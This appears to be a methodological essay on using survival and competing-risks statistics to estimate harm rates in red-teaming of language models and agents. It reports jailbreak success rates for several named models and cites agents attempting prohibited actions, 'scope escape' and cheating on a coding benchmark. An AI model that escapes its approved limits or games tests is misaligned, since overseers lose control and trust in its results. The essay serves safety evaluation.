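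In both experiments, the judge counted an output as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so the bounds apply to the appearance of those terms rather than to usable instructions. The method also needs token probabilities and internal activations, which outside testers of a closed model usually lack. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) likewise calculates bounds free of sampling error for a single prompt. Its bounds are on the probability that the output satisfies a safety property.

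### Runs with different caps

Events over exposure assumes that the hazard stays constant. The *Kaplan-Meier estimator*, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, doesn't need that assumption. It estimates the hazard separately at each attempt, using only the runs still under observation, and multiplies the chances of getting through:

Ŝ(n) = (1 − d₁/r₁) × (1 − d₂/r₂) × … × (1 − dₙ/rₙ),

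where r_j is the number of runs that reach attempt j and d_j is the number with their first harm there. Here are ten invented runs with caps of 5, 10 or 20 attempts:

| Run | Cap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Harm at attempt 2 |
| 2 | 5 | No harm |
| 3 | 10 | Harm at attempt 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 10 | No harm |
| 6 | 20 | Harm at attempt 8 |
| 7 | 20 | Harm at attempt 15 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 20 | No harm |

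The estimate changes only at attempts where a harm occurs:

| Attempt | Runs reaching it | Harms | Share getting through | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90.0% |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80.0% |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 68.6% |
| 15 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 51.4% |

Each run counts for as long as the testers observed it. Nine runs reach attempt 4, and one of them produces harm there. Run 2 then stops at its cap of 5 attempts, which leaves seven runs at attempt 8. Runs 4 and 5 stop at attempt 10, and only four runs reach attempt 15.

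The estimated probability of harm within 20 attempts is 48.6%. The simple share of runs with harm, 4 out of 10, is too low because it counts runs 2, 4 and 5 as if they would have produced no harm by attempt 20. Dropping those three runs gives 4 out of 7, or 57%, which is too high because runs 1 and 3 also had short caps and are kept only because they produced harm.

Ten runs can't support a precise estimate. The usual variance formula, named after the statistician Major Greenwood, is

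Var(Ŝ(n)) = Ŝ(n)² × Σ d_j / (r_j(r_j − d_j)),

where the sum runs over attempts up to n. Applied on the log-log scale that Talokar and colleagues use, it gives a 95% interval for survival past attempt 20 of 14% to 80%. Most of the uncertainty comes from attempt 15, where a single harm among four runs lowers the curve by 17 points. Clark and colleagues suggest cutting off the plot before such a thin tail. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, insist on printing the number still at risk below the curve, so that readers can see where it becomes thin.

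D'Arrigo and colleagues also list the assumptions that censoring is uninformative and that survival is the same for patients who join early and late. For red-teaming, this means the caps must be unrelated to risk and the model can't change during the test. Even caps fixed before sampling, like those of Davidov and colleagues, may depend on the prompt. If testers give mild prompts short caps and hostile prompts long ones, the later part of a pooled curve describes mostly hostile prompts and overstates the risk for the whole set. Testers should then estimate separate curves or weight the runs.

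### Medians and restricted means

The median time to harm is the attempt by which half of the runs have produced a harmful output. In the ten runs above, survival never falls below 51.4%, so the data don't give a median. This is common in medicine too. D'Arrigo and colleagues cite a study of 94 glaucoma patients in which the median time until the disease progressed was 12 months for those with low antioxidant levels. For those with high levels, the survival curve never reached 50%. With a hazard of 1 in 1,000 per attempt, the median is 693 attempts, and a test capped at 100 attempts will almost never reach it.

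The ordinary mean also can't be estimated, because it depends on the whole survival curve, including the part beyond the cap. If we assume a constant hazard, the 4 harms in 114 attempts across the ten runs give a rate of 3.5% per attempt, which implies a median of 20 attempts and a mean of about 29. But that mean relies on extrapolating beyond the cap, where there is no data.

The *restricted mean* limits the question to a stated horizon. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, define it as the mean of min(T, t*), where t* is the horizon, and compare it to a life expectancy over the next t* years. It equals the area under the survival curve up to t*. When time comes in whole attempts, this is a sum:

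S(0) + S(1) + … + S(t* − 1).

For the ten runs and a horizon of 20, the sum is 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.686 + 5 × 0.514, or 14.4. A run capped at 20 attempts would therefore last 14.4 attempts on average before harm or the cap ended it. This number can be interpreted only with its horizon, since a cap of 10 would give a smaller number for the same model. *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes* advises researchers to choose a relevant horizon, ideally in advance, and to make sure that enough patients are still at risk at that point.

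### An application to tool-using agents

Talokar and colleagues apply these methods to five models from 2025 acting as agents. They tested 44 harmful behaviours in four wordings each, for a total of 176 cases. They tried up to ten of their ten-turn attack strategies on each case. A case with no success after ten strategies is censored.

They plot one minus the Kaplan-Meier survival estimate, which they call a *discovery curve*. Because every case has the same cap, the curve shows the share of cases in which an attack had succeeded within a given number of strategies. Its value at ten strategies is the attack success rate. The rate in English was 85% for Qwen3-Next, about 68% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% for Gemini 3 Flash, 44% for GPT-5.1 and about 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

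The final success rate doesn't reflect how soon the attacks succeeded, so Talokar and colleagues also calculate the *Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery*, or RMJD, which is the sum of the discovery curve over strategies 1 to 10. A case scores 10 points if the first strategy succeeds, 1 if only the tenth does and 0 if none does, and the RMJD is the average over cases. If two models are each jailbroken in half of all cases, one always by the first strategy and the other always by the tenth, both have a success rate of 50%, but their RMJDs are 5 and 0.5. In the experiment, the five models ranked in much the same order by RMJD as by a separate score for how much of the harmful task each agent completed.

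Talokar and colleagues compare languages with a *Cox model*, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the hazard. Their model gives each harmful intent its own baseline hazard, so an easy intent in one language isn't compared with a hard one in another. A hazard ratio below 1 means an attack in that language was less likely than one in English to succeed at the next strategy. The ratio's 95% interval was 0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu on Qwen3-Next and 1.18 to 2.08 for Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash. All six intervals for GPT-5.1 included 1.

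Five of the 18 intervals across three models excluded 1, while chance alone would produce about one such interval. Some of those five are borderline, such as the interval for Hindi on Qwen3-Next, which has an upper limit of 0.98. The Telugu result is stronger, but it doesn't show that Qwen3-Next is safer in Telugu. Talokar and colleagues found that the attacks fell short mainly because the agent used its tools imperfectly in other languages and failed to deliver what the attacker wanted.

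The intervals may also be too narrow, because the survival analysis treats the 176 cases as independent even though they include four wordings of each behaviour. For GPT-5.1's 44% success rate, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points if the cases are independent and about 15 if the four wordings always give the same result. Royston and Parmar stress that when a hazard ratio changes over time, a single estimate of it depends on how long the study lasted and has no clear meaning. They prefer to report the difference in restricted means, which remains valid whatever the shape of the survival curves.

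Talokar and colleagues also count a case as a success if an attack works in any of the seven languages. By that measure, GPT-5.1's rate rises from 44% in English to 77%. They present this as the risk from an attacker who can switch languages. However, such an attacker gets up to 70 tries instead of 10, so some of the increase may come from the extra tries alone. Running 70 strategies in English would show how much of the increase they explain.

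## Estimating risk when harms and refusals compete

In the calculations so far, a run can end only with a harmful output or at the budget. In the invented log of 1,000 conversations, the model closed 636 and another 25 ended in harm B. To estimate the risk of harm A, a developer has to decide how to treat those 661 conversations. Three plausible calculations put the risk within ten turns at 1.3%, 2.0% and 3.5%. If the conversations could run to 50 turns, the same calculations would give 1.9%, 9.5% and 31%.

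### From hazards to cumulative incidence

Each type of ending k has a *cause-specific hazard* h_k(t), the probability that a run still open at attempt t ends there in that particular way. The total hazard h(t) is the sum over all types of ending. A run can produce harm A at attempt t only if nothing ended it earlier, so the probability of harm A at exactly attempt t is h_A(t) multiplied by the probability of getting through every earlier attempt. Adding these probabilities up to attempt K gives the *cumulative incidence*:

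F_k(K) = Σ h_k(t) × (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t−1)),

where the sum runs over t = 1 to K.

The log comes from constant hazards per turn of 0.002 for harm A, 0.004 for harm B and 0.10 for a terminating refusal. On turn 1, two of the 1,000 conversations produce harm A, four produce harm B and 100 end in a refusal, which leaves 894. On turn 2, the same 0.2% hazard applies to those 894 conversations and adds about 1.8 cases of harm A. Only about 365 conversations remain at the start of turn 10, which adds 0.7 cases. The total through turn 10 is 12.7 cases of harm A, or 1.3% of the original conversations.

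With constant hazards the sum simplifies to

F_k(K) = (h_k / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

The bracket approaches 1 as K grows, so the cumulative incidence of harm A cannot exceed 0.002/0.106, or 1.9%, however long the conversations run. The limit is low because nearly all conversations end in some other way first.

### The Aalen-Johansen estimator

Real hazards are unknown and may change from turn to turn. The *Aalen-Johansen estimator*, which Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen published in 1978, extends the Kaplan-Meier method to several types of ending. It starts with every run open and an incidence of zero, and repeats four steps at each attempt:

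1. Count the runs still under observation and the endings of each type.
2. Divide the number of harms by the number of runs under observation to estimate the hazard of harm.
3. Multiply that hazard by the estimated share of runs open just before the attempt, and add the result to the incidence of harm.
4. Reduce the share still open by the fraction of runs that ended at this attempt in any way.

A run that reaches its cap leaves the count in step 1, but it isn't an ending and doesn't change the share still open.

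Suppose that, in the ten runs from the Kaplan-Meier example, the model had closed run 8 at attempt 3 and run 5 at attempt 6. In the original example, both runs reached their caps without a harmful output.

| Attempt | Runs observed | Ending | Added to incidence of harm | Incidence of harm | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Harm | 100% × 1/10 = 10.0 points | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 9 | Closed | None | 10.0% | 80.0% |
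| 4 | 8 | Harm | 80.0% × 1/8 = 10.0 points | 20.0% | 70.0% |
| 6 | 6 | Closed | None | 20.0% | 58.3% |
| 8 | 5 | Harm | 58.3% × 1/5 = 11.7 points | 31.7% | 46.7% |
| 15 | 3 | Harm | 46.7% × 1/3 = 15.6 points | 47.2% | 31.1% |

The harm at attempt 8 adds more than 10 points because run 2 had reached its cap of five attempts, and the runs still under observation now stand in for it. No run stands in for the two that the model closed, because we know that no harm will follow in them.

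With the closed runs censored, the ordinary Kaplan-Meier method gives a 58.0% probability of harm within 20 attempts, up from 48.6% before the change. The estimate rose even though the same four harms occurred at the same attempts. The only change was that the model closed two harmless conversations early.

When every run has the same cap and nobody quits early, the cumulative incidence is a simple proportion, which for harm A in the large log is 13 out of 1,000. The Aalen-Johansen estimator becomes useful when caps differ or testers abandon some runs for reasons unrelated to risk.

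### What one minus Kaplan-Meier measures

Censoring every other ending and subtracting the Kaplan-Meier estimate from 1 amounts to calculating

Σ h_A(t) × (1 − h_A(1)) × … × (1 − h_A(t−1)).

This is the formula for cumulative incidence with h_A in place of the total hazard h inside the brackets. Since h_A is never larger than h, each term is at least as large as the corresponding term for cumulative incidence. The excess therefore follows from the formulas alone, whether or not refusals and harms are related.

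| Calculation | By turn 10 | By turn 50 | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative incidence | 1.3% | 1.9% | The share of conversations that produce harm A |
| One minus Kaplan-Meier | 2.0% | 9.5% | The share that would produce it if nothing else could end a conversation and the hazard of harm A stayed the same |
| Harm A after dropping refused conversations | 3.5% | 31% | The share among conversations that turned out not to end in refusal |

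The figures are calculated from the hazards, so the figures for turn 50 assume that the hazards stay constant after turn 10. Dividing the log's rounded counts, 13 by 364, gives 3.6% rather than 3.5%.

One minus Kaplan-Meier estimates the net risk, which *The Loss or the Architecture* (Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis, 2026) describes as the risk in a world where the competing causes don't exist. If the model couldn't close conversations but harm B could still end them, the estimated risk by turn 10 would be 1.9%. If conversations continued after harm B but the model could still close them, it would be 1.3%, almost the same as the original figure, because harm B ends so few conversations. All such figures assume that the closed conversations would have continued like the open ones, and we can't confirm this from the log.

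An estimate that drops the refused conversations can't be applied at the start of a conversation, because nobody knows then whether the model will end it with a refusal. It also doesn't estimate what the risk would be if the model never refused. By turn 50, nearly every conversation that avoided a refusal has ended in harm A or harm B, so the estimate approaches one third, which is harm A's share of the two hazards. It would approach one third even if both hazards were a thousand times smaller.

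Adding up the estimates for all the endings is a quick check. Cumulative incidences and the share of conversations still open always add up to 100%. By turn 50, one minus Kaplan-Meier gives 9.5% for harm A, 18.2% for harm B and 99.5% for refusal, a total of 127%.

In a log of this size, chance can hide the difference between the methods. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 13 harms in 1,000 conversations runs from 0.7% to 2.2%, which includes the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 2.0%. A log of 100,000 conversations would give a much narrower interval, but the two methods would still differ by 0.7 percentage points.

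### Heart failure and a failing device

Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, followed 16,237 heart-failure patients for five years after they were admitted to hospital in Ontario. In that time 5,970 died of cardiovascular causes and 4,245 of other causes. The cumulative incidence of cardiovascular death was 36.8%, which is 5,970 divided by 16,237. One minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate, with other deaths censored, gave 43.0%. A cardiologist who planned services using the second figure would overestimate cardiovascular deaths by about a sixth.

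Reliability engineers more often have a use for the larger figure. Meeker (2016), in *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, describes 30 units of a product called Device-G, which had a design life of 300,000 cycles but was failing sooner than expected. According to *deviceg*, the documentation for a copy of the data, voltage spikes during electric storms destroyed an unprotected electronic component in some units. Others failed from normal wear, which began to show after 100,000 cycles. Meeker lists how each unit failed, and *Asymmetry approach to study for chemotherapy treatment and devices failure times data* (2020) lists when. Combining the two lists gives these results at 300,000 cycles:

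| Failure mode | Units | Cumulative incidence | One minus Kaplan-Meier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 15 | 50% | 52% |
| Wear-out | 7 | 23% | 44% |
| Still working | 8 | | |

The two Kaplan-Meier figures add up to 96%, although only 73% of the units failed. Most of the surge failures came early, with 12 of the 30 units destroyed before the first wear-out failure at 147,000 cycles. The method therefore barely changes the estimate for surges, but it nearly doubles the estimate for wear-out because it censors those 12 units.

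Surges account for 50 percentage points of the failures, but completely shielding the vulnerable component would lower the total only from 73% to 44%, because some of the units saved would wear out before 300,000 cycles. Predicting the effect of shielding is a net-risk question, and the statistics package JMP has a command for it. JMP's *Competing Causes* (2026) explains how to omit a cause and recalculate survival as if that cause were no longer a hazard.

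The 44% figure assumes that surges and wear are independent, which JMP also states as a condition of its method. Agrawal, Mitra and Ganguly (2022) consider this assumption too simple for Device-G in *A Model for Censored Reliability Data with Two Dependent Failure Modes*, because some unknown mechanism may link the two modes. For instance, surges that don't destroy a unit might still make it wear faster. They fit a joint model in which some shocks affect both modes. The cumulative incidences of 50% and 23% don't require independence, because they only describe what happened to the 30 units.

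### How large the error gets

Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, derive an expression for the size of the excess. Imagine that every person has a time for each event, including the events that something else prevented. If one minus Kaplan-Meier correctly estimates the risk without competing events, then

(net risk − cumulative incidence) / net risk = P(a competing event comes first | the event would have occurred by time t).

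In the log, a refusal or harm B prevents 36% of the harm A cases that would occur by turn 10 if nothing else could end a conversation, and 80% of those that would occur by turn 50. The corresponding figure is 14% for cardiovascular death in the Ontario data and 47% for wear-out in Device-G.

One minus Kaplan-Meier can therefore overstate risk even when the event is rare. *Risk Stratification and Factors Associated with Heart Failure Hospitalization During Osimertinib Therapy* studies a rare complication in patients taking a cancer drug. During treatment, 169 patients went to hospital with heart failure and 268 died first. One minus Kaplan-Meier exceeded the cumulative incidence by only 3% at one year and 5% at three. Over the whole period of observation, there were 2,155 competing deaths, and the excess reached 28% at three years. A model that closes most hostile conversations is closer to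 this second case, where competing events are common. In the log, one minus Kaplan-Meier exceeds the cumulative incidence by 56% after only ten turns.

The mistake is common in medicine. Jeanselme and colleagues cite a review of 100 publications in which nearly half used Kaplan-Meier despite competing risks, and a third of those overestimated the risk by more than 10%. Their own example uses data from 4,434 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. US guidelines recommend cholesterol-lowering drugs for people over 40 whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10%. Accounting for deaths from other causes spared 1.8% of the population unnecessary treatment, but left another 0.2% untreated who did develop the disease.

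Ignoring competing deaths also led to overtreatment 3.5 times as often in men as in women. Jeanselme and colleagues attribute this to men's higher risk of dying from something else, but that risk was only slightly higher, at 18.9% against 16.8%. Men were also nearly twice as likely to develop cardiovascular disease, which probably put more of them near the threshold for treatment. The error is larger for groups with more competing events, a general result that doesn't depend on this example.

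The same problem can distort a comparison between types of prompt. Suppose requests about weapons and requests about harassment both have a hazard of harm of 0.002 per turn, but the model closes 30% of open weapons conversations at each turn and only 1% of open harassment conversations. One minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate gives a 2.0% risk of harm within ten turns for both. The cumulative incidences are 0.6% for weapons and 1.9% for harassment, so a developer who used Kaplan-Meier to forecast incidents would predict about three times as many weapons incidents as would occur, but nearly the right number for harassment.

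### Two kinds of regression

Testers often want to know how a feature of a run, such as the language or the version of the model, affects the risk. With one type of event, a Cox model of the hazard also describes the feature's effect on the probability of the event. With competing events, the effect on the hazard and the effect on the probability are separate, and each has its own regression.

A *cause-specific Cox model* estimates how much the feature multiplies the cause-specific hazard. It treats runs ended by a competing event as censored, which is valid here because the hazard concerns only runs that are still open. Converting the result into a probability while ignoring the other hazards is a mistake.

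The *Fine-Gray model*, which Jason Fine and Robert Gray introduced in 1999, uses a different hazard. Its *subdistribution hazard* is the probability of the event at time t among everyone who has not yet had *that* event, including those whom a competing event has already removed. In discrete time,

λ_k(t) = [F_k(t) − F_k(t−1)] / [1 − F_k(t−1)].

Closed conversations stay in the denominator, even though they can no longer produce harm, because multiplying the terms 1 − λ_k(t) then gives exactly 1 − F_k. A regression on this hazard therefore describes the cumulative incidence directly.

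Kaewkungwal (2025), in *The Grammar of Science*, shows the effect of the denominator with an example of 20 patients followed for 14 months. Eight patients are still free of any event going into month 14, and three of them have event 1 that month, so the cause-specific hazard is 3/8. The subdistribution hazard is 3/14 because its denominator also includes the six patients who have already had event 2. Combining the hazards across all the months gives a risk of event 1 of 58% with the cause-specific hazards of event 1 alone and 45% with the subdistribution hazards. The 45% matches the observed proportion, since nine of the 20 patients had event 1.

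The two regressions can give different results for the same feature. In the Ontario data, heart-failure patients who also had cancer had a subdistribution hazard ratio of 0.82 for cardiac death, meaning that fewer of them died of heart disease. On its own, this ratio might suggest that cancer protects the heart. But the cause-specific ratio was 0.96, not significantly different from 1, so cancer patients who were still alive died of heart disease at about the usual rate. Cancer raised the hazard of death from other causes by 85%, so more of these patients died of something else before they could die of heart disease.

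Austin and colleagues recommend Fine-Gray regression for predicting how often an event will occur and cause-specific regression for studying what causes it, and they advise reporting both for every type of event. Statistical Horizons' *for causal analysis of competing risks* argues that Fine-Gray regression is not valid for causal inference and that researchers should use cause-specific hazards instead. The cancer example supports the warning about Fine-Gray regression, but a difference in cause-specific hazards is not, in general, a causal effect either, as Young and colleagues concluded. In a randomised comparison of two models, the total effect is the difference between their cumulative incidences, which can be estimated without regression.

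Subdistribution hazard ratios are also easy to misread. Kaewkungwal interprets a ratio of 0.65 as a 35% lower cumulative incidence, which is nearly right when the event is rare. But if half the comparison group has the event, a ratio of 0.65 gives the other group a cumulative incidence of 1 − 0.5^0.65, or 36%, which is only 27% lower than the comparison group's 50%.

Alberge and colleagues compared three training objectives and four neural networks for predicting risk from many features, using ten sets of competing-risks data. Training the network to predict cumulative incidence directly, with weights to allow for censoring, improved the predicted probabilities about twice as much as choosing a good network did. None of the choices noticeably affected how well the models ranked people by risk. Jeanselme and colleagues' neural networks likewise improved the probabilities but changed the ranking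 little. Ignoring competing endings may therefore matter little to a red team that only wants to find its most dangerous prompts, at least if refusals don't vary much between prompts, but it will matter more to a team that reports a rate.

### A model that refuses sooner

A therapy can reduce deaths from cancer merely by increasing deaths from heart disease, as Sierra, McLean and colleagues point out in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* (2026). A language model's harm rate can fall in a similar way. For example, a new version might close 30% of open conversations at each turn instead of 10%, with nothing else changed.

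| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of harm A per turn | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Cumulative incidence of harm A by turn 10 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Cumulative incidence of harm B by turn 10 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Conversations closed by turn 10 | 64% | 95% |
| Average length in turns | 6.4 | 3.2 |

The incidence of harm A has halved, but the new version is just as likely as the old one to produce it on any turn that takes place. Users who don't come back after the model closes a conversation benefit from the lower incidence, but an attacker can open a new conversation. Over 1,000 turns, the attacker will get two cases of harm A on average from either version, but will have to open about 314 conversations with the new version instead of 157 with the old one. Early closing helps against this attacker if new conversations are difficult to open, for instance because the provider suspends accounts.

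It also helps if an attack needs time to develop. If harm A could occur only from turn 6 onwards, 58% of conversations with the old version would reach that turn, compared with 16% with the new one. Testers can check whether an attack needs time by plotting the cause-specific hazard against the turn number. In the log the hazard is flat, so the attacker loses nothing by starting again.

A Fine-Gray analysis of the two versions gives a subdistribution hazard ratio of about 0.5 over the ten turns. But the ratio falls from 1 at the first turn, when neither version has closed any conversations yet, to about 0.1 at the tenth. The usual Fine-Gray model assumes a constant ratio, so it fits poorly here.

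### Agents that can finish, stop or escape

Bouke applies the same mathematics to agents working on a task in up to K attempts. A run can end when the agent completes the task within its authority, when it stops safely by declaring the task infeasible or handing it to a human, or when it has an effect outside the limits its operator approved, which Bouke calls *scope escape*. If a monitor can shut the agent down, a shutdown also ends the run. A run still going after K attempts is censored.

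The hazard of escape is a product:

e = a × b,

where a is the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope and b, the *boundary yield*, is the probability that such an attempt takes effect. If an agent tries something forbidden on 5% of its attempts and the environment lets a fifth of those through, e is 1%. A blocked attempt doesn't end the run, so the agent may try again. Halving a and halving b reduce e equally, but developers mostly influence a through training, while operators mostly influence b through permissions and isolation. The two aren't fully separate, since an agent may try different things after the environment blocks it.

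In one evaluation that Bouke cites, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3, so recording only the successes would miss most of the attempts. In another, restoring a weakened rule reduced loss of control from 62% to 0% while the dangerous tools still worked, so the whole improvement came from fewer attempts. The cause is harder to identify in ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases, and in 9% when it could flag a task for a human. The model may have stopped safely before it would have cheated, or the option to flag may have made it less inclined to cheat. The published totals fit both explanations.

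If s, g and e are the constant per-attempt hazards of completion, safe stopping and escape, and h is their sum, the cumulative incidence of escape within K attempts is (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]. Bouke compares two agents that never stop safely and are as likely to escape as to finish. The probability of escape within ten attempts is 0.0915 if both hazards are 0.01, and 0.446 if both are 0.10. With an unlimited budget, half the runs would end in escape in either case, but the agent with the higher hazards would tend to escape sooner. The ratio of completions to escapes therefore can't describe the risk unless the report also gives the budget or the total hazard.

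Safe stopping matters most when the task is impossible. An agent with an unlimited budget and a 0.1% chance of escape per attempt will eventually escape if it never stops safely. If it also has a 1% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, the probability that it ever escapes falls to 0.001/0.011, or 9%.

If an operator is willing to accept a probability ε of escape, the largest admissible budget is

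K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

When the tolerance ε is at least e/h, the formula doesn't apply and any budget is acceptable. For harm A in the log, e is 0.002 and h is 0.106, so a tolerance of 1.5% allows conversations of up to 14 turns. A developer who relied on one minus Kaplan-Meier would cap them at 7. At a tolerance of 2%, no cap is necessary because the incidence never exceeds 1.9%.

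These limits apply to one run. If runs are independent, the probability of at least one escape in N runs is 1 − (1 − F_E(K))^N, where F_E(K) is the cumulative incidence of escape in each run. In the log, ten separate conversations of ten turns produce harm A at least once 12% of the time, while one conversation with a cap of 100 turns does so only 1.9% of the time. The model has almost certainly closed the longer conversation well before turn 100. If the runs share an environment or a common weakness, they may succeed or fail together, and the probability for ten conversations could be from 1.3% to 13%.

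K_max also relies on the hazards staying the same when the budget changes. An agent that knows it has three attempts left may take risks that it would not take with thirty. A cumulative incidence measured with a budget of 20 is valid for that budget but may be wrong for any other, so Bouke asks evaluators to state whether the agent knew its budget.

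## Correcting for stopping that depends on the outcome

The Kaplan-Meier and Aalen-Johansen estimators use the runs still under observation to represent those that stopped early. This works if both groups are equally likely to produce harm later. But if testers drop the prompts that look unlikely to produce harm, the remaining prompts are riskier than the dropped ones, and the estimated risk is too high.

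### What the decision to stop depends on

*Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) distinguishes two assumptions. *Completely independent censoring* means that the stopping time is unrelated to the time to harm and to every recorded feature of the run. *Conditionally independent censoring* is the weaker assumption that, among runs with the same recorded features, the stopping time is unrelated to the time to harm. In a clinical trial at one hospital, patients who join late have a shorter follow-up for reasons unrelated to their health. In a trial at several hospitals, the length of follow-up may also depend on the hospital, so the analysis must account for the hospital.

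If neither assumption holds, the censoring is informative. For a red team, the possibilities look like this:

| Stopping depends on | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the run | Every prompt has a cap of 50 attempts | Use the ordinary estimators |
| Recorded facts only | Testers often quit when the judge's logged score is low | Weight the runs, or estimate separate curves |
| Something unrecorded | A tester quits on a hunch | Calculate bounds, assume a degree of dependence, or run an experiment |

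Harmless verdicts alone can't cause this problem. When testers sample a fixed prompt until its first harmful output, every run still open at attempt 11 has the same history of ten harmless outputs, so a rule that uses only the verdicts and the attempt number can't pick out the safer runs. To do that, testers need extra information, such as a graded score, the subject of the prompt or an impression of how firmly the model refused. If they record this information whenever they stop, they may be able to correct for it later.

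*A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* suggests that researchers who suspect informative censoring check which factors predict that a patient will be lost to follow-up, and whether the same factors predict the event. A red team could compare the scores of abandoned and continued runs, then check whether low-scoring runs that continued took longer to produce a harmful output.

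### Which way the estimate moves

Suppose a red team has 1,000 prompts. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful output on the 500 hard prompts and a 1% chance on the 500 easy ones. After ten attempts, about 495 hard and 452 easy prompts have produced nothing harmful. The testers then drop 90% of the remaining hard prompts at random and continue with the rest up to attempt 100.

If the testers had dropped no prompts, 9.5% of the hard prompts and 63.4% of the easy ones would have produced harm by attempt 100, or 36% overall. The pooled Kaplan-Meier estimate is 57%. The error starts at attempt 11, where the pooled hazard is 0.91% instead of 0.53% because nearly all the remaining prompts are easy. If the testers had instead dropped 90% of the easy prompts, the estimate would have been 17%.

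| Practice | Runs that leave early | Kaplan-Meier estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testers abandon prompts that look hopeless | Those with long times to harm | Too high |
| Testers abandon prompts just before they would succeed | Those with short times to harm | Too low |
| Testers move attempts from unpromising prompts to promising ones | Those with long times to harm | Too high |
| The provider suspends an account after a near-miss | Those with short times to harm | Too low |

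Some rules cause testers to abandon a prompt just before it succeeds, though few would do so deliberately. A team might hand its promising attacks to a specialist, or require staff to stop once an output begins to look dangerous. The dermatology guide describes a similar situation, in which patients whose drug works poorly are more likely to move to another hospital. Researchers then lose track of people who were about to stop taking the drug, so patients appear to stay on it longer than they do.

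Moving attempts towards promising prompts is often a good way to find harmful outputs, and it is a problem only when somebody uses the results to estimate a rate for the whole set of prompts. The log contains the information needed to correct that estimate if a logged score determined the moves, but not if testers followed their instincts.

An account suspension that prevents any return is a competing event, like a terminating refusal, so the cumulative incidence needs no correction for it. It biases only the estimate of net risk, because it removes conversations that had come close to harm. One near-miss may also end every other run on the same account. Those runs stop for reasons unrelated to their own risk, unless the testers grouped similar prompts on the same account, so it helps to assign prompts to accounts at random.

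### Weighting the runs that remain

In the example, one in ten of the remaining hard prompts stayed in the test, so giving each of them a weight of 10 makes up for the nine that left. The roughly 50 hard prompts that stayed again count as about 495, the easy prompts keep a weight of 1, and the hazard at attempt 11 returns to 0.53%. The weighted Kaplan-Meier estimate at attempt 100 is 36%, which is correct.

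Statisticians call these *inverse-probability-of-censoring weights*. Let p_k be the probability that testers abandon a run after attempt k, given what they have recorded about it by then and given that it is still open. A run still under observation at attempt t has the weight

w(t) = 1 / [(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_(t−1))].

The estimated hazard at attempt t is the total weight of the runs whose first harmful output occurs at that attempt, divided by the total weight of all runs observed at that attempt. Multiplying the chances of getting through each attempt gives the survival curve, as before. Suppose testers abandon half the low-scoring conversations after turn 3 and a fifth of the remaining low-scoring ones after turn 6. A low-scoring conversation still open at turn 7 then has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.8), or 2.5.

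In medicine, researchers usually have to estimate the p_k. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes a logistic regression that predicts, at each visit, whether a patient will drop out. Its inputs include the patient's baseline characteristics, measurements that change over time and the visit number. For a red team, attempts or turns take the place of visits, and the changing measurements could be the judge's scores so far.

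Weighting corrects for outcome-dependent stopping only if the weights differ between runs. *Informative Censoring*, an article on hospital deaths from COVID-19, introduces the method with 100 patients, of whom 80 go home alive before day 30. Each of the 20 who remain receives a weight of 5. But giving everyone the same weight is equivalent to the ordinary Kaplan-Meier method, which would overstate the risk of death because hospitals send home the patients who are recovering. A useful correction gives a large weight to a patient who has nearly recovered but is still in hospital, and a weight close to 1 to a patient on a ventilator, because no hospital would have discharged that patient.

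The method's best-known clinical use is probably in AIDS research. Robins and Finkelstein (2000), in *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial*, reanalysed a trial of the antibiotic bactrim in which many patients had switched to the other therapy or stopped treatment. Because comparing the groups as originally assigned would mix the effects of the two therapies, they treated patients as censored when they first stopped or switched. Sicker patients may be more likely to switch, so Robins and Finkelstein weighted the remaining patients using measurements of health doctors had recorded during the trial. This gave evidence that bactrim improved survival.

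Cancer researchers face the same difficulty when patients in a control group can switch to the new drug after their disease gets worse. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* lists five assumptions behind the weights, which have fairly direct equivalents in red-teaming:

- *No unmeasured confounding.* The recorded facts include everything that affects both the decision to stop and the time to harm.
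- *Positivity.* Every kind of run has some chance of continuing.
- *Consistency.* "Continuing the run" has one clear meaning, and the continued runs show what would have happened to the others under that meaning.
- *Correct model specification.* The formula for the probability of stopping is right.
- *No measurement error.* The recorded scores are the ones that influenced the testers, without added noise.

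Analysts can't use the log to rule out unmeasured confounding. If testers quit partly because of the model's tone, and nobody recorded the tone, the weighted estimate may still be wrong by an unknown amount.

Positivity is easier to check. Suppose the testers in the example had dropped every hard prompt after attempt 10. The required weight for hard prompts would be 1/0, and there would be none left to apply it to. The easy prompts would keep a weight of 1, and the estimate would be 62%. But the log would contain no information about hard prompts after attempt 10, so the true risk by attempt 100 could be anywhere from 32%, if none of them went on to produce harm, to 82%, if all of them did.

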